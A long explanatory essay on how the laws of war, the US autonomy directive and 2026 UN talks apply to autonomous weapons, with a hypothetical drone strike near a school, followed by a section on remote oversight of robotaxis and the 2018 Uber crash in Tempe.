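The laws of war still apply when a commander has lost contact with her drone. Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but their attacks are still limited by customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. At a round table of IIHL (2021), an Italian institute for humanitarian law, a speaker from the Israel Defense Forces said in a personal capacity that customary law is widely thought to require some precautions, though states disagree about their scope.

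### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 of the Protocol requires armed forces to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A lorry can therefore gain or lose that status from one trip to the next. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting (Article 51(3)), and nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight (Article 41). If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, armed forces must treat him as one (Article 50(1)).

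Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that an attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example of such an attack: an autonomous weapon is sent to attack troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike. Using the loitering munition over the town, with its 95% chance of at least one false match, would also be indiscriminate by this standard.

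An attack that hits the right target must still be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law gives no formula for weighing the two. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so a terrible outcome does not prove that an attack was unlawful. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of hospital patients after a strike cuts off their electricity.

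Article 57 requires precautions from people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia explains that armed forces cannot rely only on earlier estimates of harm and must account for changes on the ground.

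### Legal review and software updates

Article 36 requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore reject a weapon or approve it with conditions, such as allowing a munition over the open sea but not over towns. This fits the view of Wood and colleagues that examining a system alone rarely shows whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

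According to a 2019 article cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct Article 36 reviews of weapons. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are.

Machine learning makes the reviewers' job harder. Buchan points out that developers cannot always explain why a neural network produces a given result, so a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". He also lists unrepresentative training data and enemy interference as problems. If technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers on these points, he suggests the reviewers restrict the weapon to predictable surroundings, require direct human control, or refuse to approve it.

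Engineers can quickly change a drone's software after its review, whereas an artillery shell stays much the same. Buchan argues that a weapon needs another review only after a material change. He would require one for defensive software modified to attack an enemy's network, but not for a drone that has only been made lighter. Australia's defence department goes further and wants reviews of autonomous weapons to continue throughout their service.

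The weakness of the narrower approach is that retraining a target detector may change its errors without changing the weapon's purpose. Retraining made one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors worse in most conditions, and only testing could have shown whether that update was material. A sensible compromise would be to test every update and send it back to the lawyers if any error rate rises above a limit they have set. Operators also need to know about changes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in UN talks wanted modifications to lead to new training and technical support.

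Software that keeps learning during an attack is a more serious problem, because no reviewer has seen the version that chooses the target. The ICRC believes such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful everywhere.

Legal reviews may also have to cover software that does not itself fire weapons. Article 36 applies to "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan argues that this includes decision-support systems that help people find targets. He cites two Israeli systems, Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures. He thinks both systems need a legal review even though officers make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers might not have to review comparable software.

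### A launcher stops beside a school

Suppose a rocket launcher has been shelling a town, and a commander learns that it is somewhere on a 10 km stretch of road. She sends a drone to search the road for 20 minutes and attack any launcher it finds. After 14 minutes the launcher stops beside a school. No person has picked out this launcher, so the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon.

| Assessment | What people can settle before launch | What they may learn only later | Who could act on it |
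|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | A rocket launcher is military by nature | The crew is surrendering | An operator with video |
| Will the drone attack anything else? | Test results and the usual traffic | A convoy of similar lorries has arrived | An operator, or software that can reply "cannot tell" |
| Whom could the strike hurt? | The school's position and hours, and the size of the blast | The launcher is beside the school and children are outside | An operator, or software with a no-fire zone |
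| Would the harm be excessive? | A judgement for each place where the launcher might stop | A ceasefire has reduced the value of the attack | The commander, if she can reach the drone |

Before launch, the commander could wait until the children have gone home, choose a smaller warhead, or forbid the drone to fire within 150 metres of the school. If the school stands on the road, that zone covers 300 metres of road, or 3% of the search area. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires feasible precautions, and she would struggle to argue that the zone was not feasible.

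She could go wrong by relying on the average number of deaths across all possible strikes. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, each strike is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, and she must ensure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. Suppose the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere on the road, and a strike beside the school would kill 20 children. The expected number of deaths is 0.03 × 20, or 0.6, which might seem acceptable if the launcher is killing people in the town every day. The strike beside the school would still have to be lawful on its own. Some governments would reject the ICRC's approach because they weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole.

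When the drone was launched, nobody could know that the launcher would arrive at the school. If the link works and an operator is watching, she must call off the attack or suspend it until the launcher drives on. If the link has failed, only the software can act. With the no-fire zone stored on board, the drone will hold fire without having to detect any children.

If the school is missing from the map, as the one in Minab was, that safeguard fails. The legality of the launch then depends on what the commander could feasibly have found out. She probably failed in her duty to verify if a recent photograph showed a playground and nobody on her staff had looked at it, but probably not if teachers had moved their classes into an empty warehouse that morning.

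The duty to cancel also affects the drone's design. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2020) accepts that some weapons, such as artillery shells, cannot be called back after launch. But he says that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using information from outside or from their own sensors. This is reasonable, because a shell lands soon after firing, while the drone searches for 20 minutes, and much more can change in that time. A drone that has lost its link and cannot detect a school is as unable as a shell to cancel an attack that would hit one, and its longer flight leaves far more time for something to go wrong.

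### Whether the law requires a human decision

Suppose a more capable drone detects the children, estimates how many would die, weighs this against the value of destroying the launcher, and fires. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows software to make that assessment, even if the software does it well.

The ICRC's position is that the people using a weapon must comply with the law, rather than the weapon itself. The duties in Article 57 apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people can plan or decide in the legal sense. The ICRC also argues that the assessments the law requires depend too much on context for programmers to reduce them to formulas. A soldier bending down to lay his rifle on the ground may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states take it to mean surrender and others a request to talk.

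Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it. On this view, the law should demand the best application possible, rather than the best "humanly possible". Jensen's strongest official support comes from Paul Ney, who said in 2019, as the Pentagon's chief lawyer, that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". According to Ney, human control can help armed forces obey the rules but is not an end in itself. Jensen also cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the usual test of proportionality (what a reasonable military commander would conclude) could be adapted for machines.

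In an ordinary air strike, the person who releases the weapon may do little of the assessment behind it. In an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, which Jensen discusses, a fighter pilot attacks in weather too poor to see the target. A planning team that includes a lawyer has approved the attack, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot neither gathers intelligence nor analyses the law. This is a good argument against requiring the last person in the chain to make every assessment, but it does not show that machines may make them all, because people had assessed that particular target beforehand.

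Despite their opposing slogans, both sides accept that existing law covers autonomous weapons, that nobody may use one that cannot comply with it, and that people remain accountable. The ICRC does not insist that a person approve every strike, and in a submission to the UN Secretary-General it accepted that the duties to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects do "not necessarily demand direct human control". The commander who sets a no-fire zone and then loses contact could satisfy both sides.

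The disagreement is therefore about an attack that no person has assessed, even in general terms, before the software carries it out. The wording of Article 57 supports the ICRC's view that the duty falls on people, and Jensen himself reads "those who plan or decide" to include commanders at every level. But the text does not specify how much of the work they must do themselves, and commanders already rely on computers to estimate blast damage.

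Official statements do not settle this. In 2019 the UN's group of governmental experts affirmed that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that these weapons comply with the law, but did not specify when a person must exercise it. The ICRC's call for a new treaty suggests that the existing rules do not clearly contain every limit it wants. The ICRC's best practical point is that a commander today cannot assume the software will apply the law correctly. Jensen accepted in 2020 that machines lacked human-like judgement, but left open what later technology might do. *The Prompt War* found that general models weigh civilian deaths against other considerations, but did not test whether they do so as the law requires.

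### The responsibility gap

If a drone kills children, people will want to know who is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns in use, there may be no one we can fairly blame, and he called this a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns in use can change the rules by which it acts, so its maker may be unable to predict its behaviour and its operator unable to control it.

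Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and the more the aircraft makes its own choices, the less its choices can be attributed to them or to the officer who sent it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is unethical, since a just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.

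The argument for this gap applies only to a machine that behaves in ways people could not foresee, because it has learned something new or is intelligent enough to make its own choices. Autonomy alone does not create the gap. A landmine acts without anyone's approval, but the soldier who laid it on a path to a village well can answer for what happens there. In the school case, there is no gap if the school was on the map and the commander ignored it.

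There is also a legal reply to Matthias. A commander who launches a weapon whose effects she cannot understand or predict already acts wrongly, just as she would by firing blindly into a town. She is at fault for taking the risk, even if she did not foresee the particular deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports draft UN rules under which only a person could change a weapon's targets, which would rule out some of the machines Matthias had in mind.

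This reply works less well for a weapon that is predictable overall but not in each case. Suppose that good tests show one wrong strike in 1,000, the commander sets sensible limits, and the drone still hits a school bus. Everyone knew such errors would happen occasionally, but nobody could have predicted this one. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a well-aimed shell has a faulty fin. Something of moral value is still lost if the drone has replaced a soldier. Had he fired at the bus, investigators could have asked whether he was careless or malicious, and sometimes he would have been. Using drones might mean that fewer children die but that nobody is to blame for a larger share of the deaths.

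### Commanders, states and developers

**Command responsibility** fits these cases badly because it assumes a human subordinate who commits a breach, and a drone cannot commit a crime. Under Article 86(2), superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was breaking the law or about to, and failed to do what they feasibly could to stop it. The rule could still apply to a general who knows that his officers keep sending drones over schools.

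The officer who launches the drone can also be guilty for her own act. Article 85(3)(b) makes it a grave breach to launch an indiscriminate attack wilfully, knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The knowledge requirement protects people from punishment for honest mistakes, but it also leaves many careless ones outside the offence. Jensen cites the law professor Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative measures for such cases. An inquiry can end an officer's career or change an army's procedures without proof of intent.

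A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Article 91 makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and, if it violates the Protocol, liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. If one office drew the map, another trained the software and a third chose the search area, the state is responsible for all of them. But compensation requires a violation, so if the commander took every feasible precaution and the harm was unforeseeable, the Protocol gives the families no right to payment.

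A state can compensate victims' families without anyone being found guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down the airliner. It did not admit legal liability, and no court decided whether anyone on the ship was guilty.

**Developers** can be at fault if they hide a defect or falsify a test. Jensen extends responsibility to people involved in research, production and review, and concludes that there is "no accountability gap", but this goes too far. A programmer who wrote part of a classifier three years before an attack did not plan or decide upon that attack in any ordinary sense, and showing that many people had duties does not show that any of them failed. Suing the manufacturer may not work either. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors that followed precise government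 specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

### What a human approver changes

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* argues that moral and legal responsibility for using force cannot pass to a machine. Whether requiring a person to approve the strike keeps responsibility with people depends on the kind of responsibility. Moral blame requires that someone could reasonably have acted better. Criminal guilt usually requires intent or knowledge as well, while compensation requires only someone obliged or willing to pay. The table applies these requirements to four versions of the strike beside the school, assuming that the deaths were excessive in relation to the value of the launcher.

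| What happened | Moral blame | Criminal guilt | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer saw the children and approved the strike | The officer | Likely | The state is liable |
| An officer had ten seconds and a picture that did not show the school | Mainly those who gave her so little to go on | Unlikely | The state is liable if its precautions were inadequate |
| Nobody approved the strike, and the commander had ignored a school on the map | The commander | Only if she knew the harm would be excessive | The state is liable |
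| Nobody approved the strike, and nobody could have known about the school | Nobody | Nobody | Only if the state chooses to pay |

The approver in the first case could be convicted of a crime because she knew what she was doing. The approver in the second case adds little more than a name to the log, and she may be blamed for a system she barely controlled. Neither approver makes much difference to the families' claim for compensation, which depends on what the state did.

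A government could separately promise compensation for every civilian its autonomous weapons kill, whether or not anyone was at fault. Parents who lost a child in the fourth case would then receive money, but if they also wanted someone punished, no court could fairly convict anyone.

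## What governments have agreed on human control of weapons

The law on attacks does not settle how much of the work in an attack people must do themselves. Governments have addressed this in two main documents, a US policy that binds only the American armed forces and a non-binding text that a UN expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026. Both call for human judgement, but neither requires a person to approve each attack.

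### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

An officer can exercise this judgement before launch. If she sends a loitering munition to search a patch of sea for 30 minutes, she chooses the type of target, the place and the time, although the software picks the ship. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, the United States explained that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon, and that human judgement does not require manual control. The directive therefore permits a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it, depending on the weapon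 and its use.

Other requirements make the central rule more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and give them clear ways to switch it on and off. Developers must also show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which is a stricter test than performing well on a range in clear weather.

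New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Pentagon's research chief for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. In the first review, they check that the design allows for human judgement and that there is a testing plan and a preliminary legal assessment. In the second, they look at the test results, the training, the operating procedures and a full legal review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

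Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect unmanned vehicles on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment

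The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that attack objects, so a sentry gun that selected people as targets would need approval. Phalanx falls under the second exemption when it defends a crewed ship against missiles. A drone with terminal guidance falls under the first exemption if its pilot picks the target. An update that lets the same drone find its own target after losing its link gives it an autonomous mode, so it loses that exemption.

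The directive is an internal policy, so a later administration can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over rewriting them completely. The definitions determine which weapons need approval. The Pentagon could loosen the policy considerably by widening the exemptions, even if it left the phrase about human judgement unchanged.

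### How the Geneva text came about

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Supporters of new rules want another for autonomous weapons, but the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

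From 2024 to 2026 an expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings on "a set of elements of an instrument", which might or might not become a treaty. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists drafts from December 2025 and from June, July and September 2026. The group still had not agreed on the last day. According to the UN's automatic transcript, which is not an official record, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene that evening. The group finished early on 5 September, but the official date of adoption is 4 September.

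### Which weapons the text covers

The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator taking part in those steps. A weapon could meet this description even if an army used it only to destroy objects.

Shortly before the revised wording was adopted, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a weapon's purpose and main function do not matter. The group had considered proposals to define the weapons by purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Under the chair's reading, a drone whose autonomous mode meets the description is covered even if the manufacturer says that the drone is mainly for remote control and that the autonomous mode is only a backup in case of jamming.

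He also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. People planning an attack who have identified a particular formation have determined the targets themselves, but if they name a category, such as rocket launchers, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system is still a lethal autonomous weapon. The US directive makes a similar distinction, since its semi-autonomous weapons may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

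A commander who watches four launchers leave a depot and sends munitions after those four has chosen a specific group of targets. She has not chosen a specific group if she sends the munitions to attack any launcher on a 10 km road. The distinction weakens once the four launchers mix with other traffic, because the software then has to identify which vehicles belong to the group. A commander could describe her targets as a specific group when she has set only a search area and a type of vehicle.

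### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It omitted the word "meaningful", which campaigners had wanted since 2013. In September the wording became "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government could have argued that an automatic safety system was providing the control.

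The harder issue was when people have to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

The adopted text allows for the alternative. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Italy described human judgement and control as "exercised directly or indirectly", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. This wording supports the view that control lies mainly in limits set beforehand much more than the view that a person should make every consequential decision as it arises.

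Turkey recorded its interpretation of the text before joining the consensus. It said the references to control and human judgement did not create new legal standards or require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that one paragraph, as it then stood, did not rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person had already authorised. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it did not want its agreement to imply that the text's duties were customary law.

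The first of these points is reasonable, because constant control would make it impossible to use an autonomous weapon. But the reading offers much less protection if a few words of authorisation are enough. One commander might read a patrol report and then send a munition out to sea for half an hour, while another sends one over a town for ten hours. Both have authorised the weapon's limits. The agreed phrase distinguishes between these cases only if "judgement" includes knowing what is likely to be in the area and what the weapon will do.

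### What changed between December and September

The table compares the December draft with the adopted report as the chair, delegations and Human Rights Watch have described it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Law that applies | International law, in particular international humanitarian law | Only international humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
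| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | No references to either |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from both if a weapon cannot comply with the law | No paragraph on this |
| Later modifications | States should review those that significantly affect targeting or effects | No agreement on when and how to review them |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission limits | No significant changes without human intervention | An issue for further work, according to France |
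| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |

Some of these provisions had been cut before the last night. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture in the draft he circulated on 3 September. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but would accept the draft as a basis for agreement. Switzerland warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

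More cuts followed. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. It says the words removed were "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". None of these appears in the December draft, so they must have been added in a later one. Armenia welcomed the new draft's safeguards on reliability on 3 September, which supports this.

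The Washington Post's more detailed account, relayed by IANS, is based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The American and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left the room. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number many other countries had. The Post reports that the two delegations removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation, for ethical considerations, and for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

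Human Rights Watch does not mention the last of these in its list. If the provision meant that a person had to review each target after the weapon found it, it would have required a human in the loop. That would have been a large change from the December draft, which accepted that weapons might select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. The closest clause in that draft called for a human "assessment of legal obligations", especially for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. An officer could make such an assessment before launch. Depending on its wording, the provision that the delegations deleted may have been a ban on unreviewed attacks or a much more modest duty.

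The State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry did not respond to the Post. In its public statement the following week, the United States praised the agreement and said the group had lacked time to settle several issues, including when states should review modified weapons. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The U.S. and Austrian accounts are compatible, because late proposals can leave a group too little time.

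The absence of requirements for reliability and traceability matters less for law than for testing and investigations. The law already forbids commanders to fire a weapon into a town if they cannot foresee what it will do, and the chair says the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. A reliability requirement would have given governments a reason to agree on measurements, such as a detector's error rate at dusk, and a traceability requirement would have helped investigators find out why a drone attacked a bus.

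The narrower legal scope could matter outside war. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) affirmed that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons. A police force using an armed drone would have to follow that law, but the Geneva text would offer it little guidance. The chair's description of the text as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict" may be slightly broader than Human Rights Watch's, but it still leaves out ordinary policing.

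### The November conference

The expert group asked the Convention's review conference, which meets every five years, to endorse the group's text and decide what to do next. The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November.

By then a majority of the Convention's 128 parties wanted negotiations. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 supporting states in September, 70 of them parties. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

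Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It supported a new mandate for the expert group, but as a forum for discussion.

The American statement was less clear about the intended outcome. The United States asked for several years of work, more sessions each year, subgroups on particular legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. It did not reject a treaty outright, and some of its suggestions would help people draft one. But Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement in November. Turkey had also said that the expert group's work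 should not become the basis for one.

European governments took different positions in their September statements. Austria wanted negotiations at once, and Switzerland also thought they were the logical next step towards a binding agreement. France could accept negotiations but would settle for a mandate that everyone supported. Italy wanted an agreed approach without specifying its form, and Britain wanted meaningful progress with broad support. India preferred further deliberation, and China asked for a mandate acceptable to all.

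The conference gave the expert group two more years. The parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference's Swiss president. Anews reports that the group is also to recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

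There is a discouraging precedent for the word "elaborate". The previous review conference, in 2021, adopted a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures, with ten days of meetings the next year. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations then. The 2026 mandate is stronger in that it calls for an instrument rather than possible measures, and the group starts with agreed text. But the states that did not want a binding agreement in 2026 can still block one in 2028.

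Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as others did to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution in favor of negotiating an instrument, so there would be no shortage of participants. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against moving them out of the Convention, because it brings the major military powers together with other states. A separate treaty could contain stricter rules, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

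Panama suggested another possibility, Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call one. They would still have to adopt the protocol, and the Convention's practice of consensus would probably give opponents another chance to block it.

### What the agreed words would change for an attack

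The following table applies both documents to weapons discussed earlier. The last column describes what would follow if states made the expert group's text binding.

| Weapon and use | US directive, 2023 version | Expert group's text |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends targets and an officer orders each strike | Not an autonomous weapon | Not a lethal autonomous weapon |
| A pilot selects a lorry and the drone steers itself to it | Semi-autonomous, so no senior approval | Probably outside the description if the drone cannot select targets itself |
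| Phalanx defends a crewed ship while sailors supervise | Autonomous but exempt from senior approval | Covered, and lawful if its use meets existing rules |
| A munition searches a checked area of sea for a warship for 30 minutes | Needs senior approval | Covered, and probably lawful |
| The same munition searches a busy town for two hours | The law of war forbids the attack | The law of war forbids the attack |
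| A drone selects and attacks people | Needs senior approval, with no general ban | No general ban |

In these cases, the expert group's text would not clearly forbid any attack that existing law allows. Its restrictions apply to weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and using such a weapon is already unlawful. A binding version could still help, because states that now disagree about their duties would have to accept the same description of the weapons and the same requirement for human judgement. Governments would also find it harder to claim that a machine had made the decision and nobody was responsible.

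The last row shows the largest difference from the Red Cross proposals. Neither the directive nor the December draft bans autonomous weapons that target people, although the ICRC (2026) repeated its call for such a ban before the final session. The draft's restriction to "military objects" was also looser than the Red Cross's limit to objects that are military by nature.

Decision-support systems mostly fall outside both documents. An officer who approves a list of AI-recommended targets at one a minute has made the final decision, so neither document treats the software as an autonomous weapon. If she sends one munition to search for a target in an almost empty patch of sea, the weapon needs senior approval in the United States and would fall under the Geneva text. The rules apply to the second attack because of what the weapon can do, even if the officer understands that attack better and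 it puts fewer civilians at risk.

The experts have not set an acceptable error rate or said how much a commander must know about an area before launch. They also have to decide which software updates need a new legal review and how far a weapon may change its own limits during a mission. France and the United States both listed reviews of modified weapons as unresolved, so agreement on that point may be possible even if the larger dispute about a treaty continues. A rule requiring new tests whenever an update changes how a weapon identifies targets would be narrow, but it would cover an update that turns a drone with terminal guidance into one that selects its own targets.

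## Human oversight of civilian cars, drones and ships

Civilian machines are an easier test of human control than weapons, because many can stop and wait for a person when their software cannot handle a situation. A robotaxi (a driverless taxi) can stop at confusing roadworks, and the passenger loses a few minutes. Normally, nobody is trying to jam its radio link or deceive its cameras. If people cannot oversee these machines well, they are unlikely to do better with weapons.

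Some machines can stop more easily than others. A car can stop from city speed in a few seconds, and a quadcopter can hover or land. A fixed-wing drone has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land, and a large cargo ship at full speed may travel several kilometres before it stops. The ship may then drift onto rocks or lie in the path of other ships. A robotaxi that stops in a city street can also do harm, because it may block an ambulance.

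### Safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistance

A safety driver sits at the controls of a test car, watches the road and takes over at once if the software makes a mistake. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance using live video, so a delayed or broken link is immediately dangerous. A remote assistant responds to requests from the car for help or suggests a path, but the software keeps control of the steering and brakes, so remote assistance depends much less on the link. Safety drivers have to notice the software's errors themselves, while a remote assistant usually learns of a problem only if the software detects it.

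Suppose a robotaxi reaches roadworks where cones close the right-hand lane but the painted markings still lead into it. The software cannot resolve the conflict, so it stops the car and sends a request for help, with camera images, to a remote assistant. In a similar example from the newsletter Changing Lanes, the assistant replies that the right lane is closed and the left one is open. The software checks this against its sensor data, and the car drives on if the left lane looks clear. If there is an obstacle in that lane, the software can reject the advice or send another request, and the car stays where it is.

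*Fleet response* (2024), by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, likens the software's requests for human advice to phoning a friend. In a letter quoted by Futurism, Waymo said its software can use or reject the advice. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement in a reply published by the Office of Senator Markey.

Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is too few people to be driving the fleet by remote control. If all the cars were on the road and each request took 30 seconds, then by Olsen and Goodrich's formula, each car would have to drive itself for at least 21 minutes between requests.

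The average does not show the days when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant. The cars stopped safely, but the company later acknowledged that a surge of requests had delayed the replies and added to congestion.

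Remote help can also be too slow in an emergency. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a shooting in Austin exposed the limits of remote supervision when a car or the public needs urgent intervention.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the companies overstate the difference between advising and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. He is right about the second point, since an assistant who wrongly tells a car that a school bus has finished unloading contributes to a driving error if the car then passes the bus. But calling assistants drivers obscures an important difference, because an assistant who looks away for five seconds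 will usually cause a delay rather than a crash.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

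| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
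| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she turns the wheel | Starts to steer left |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. Within those limits, stopping from 44 mph would have taken about 42 metres, so the software had to start braking roughly two seconds before impact. At that point it predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

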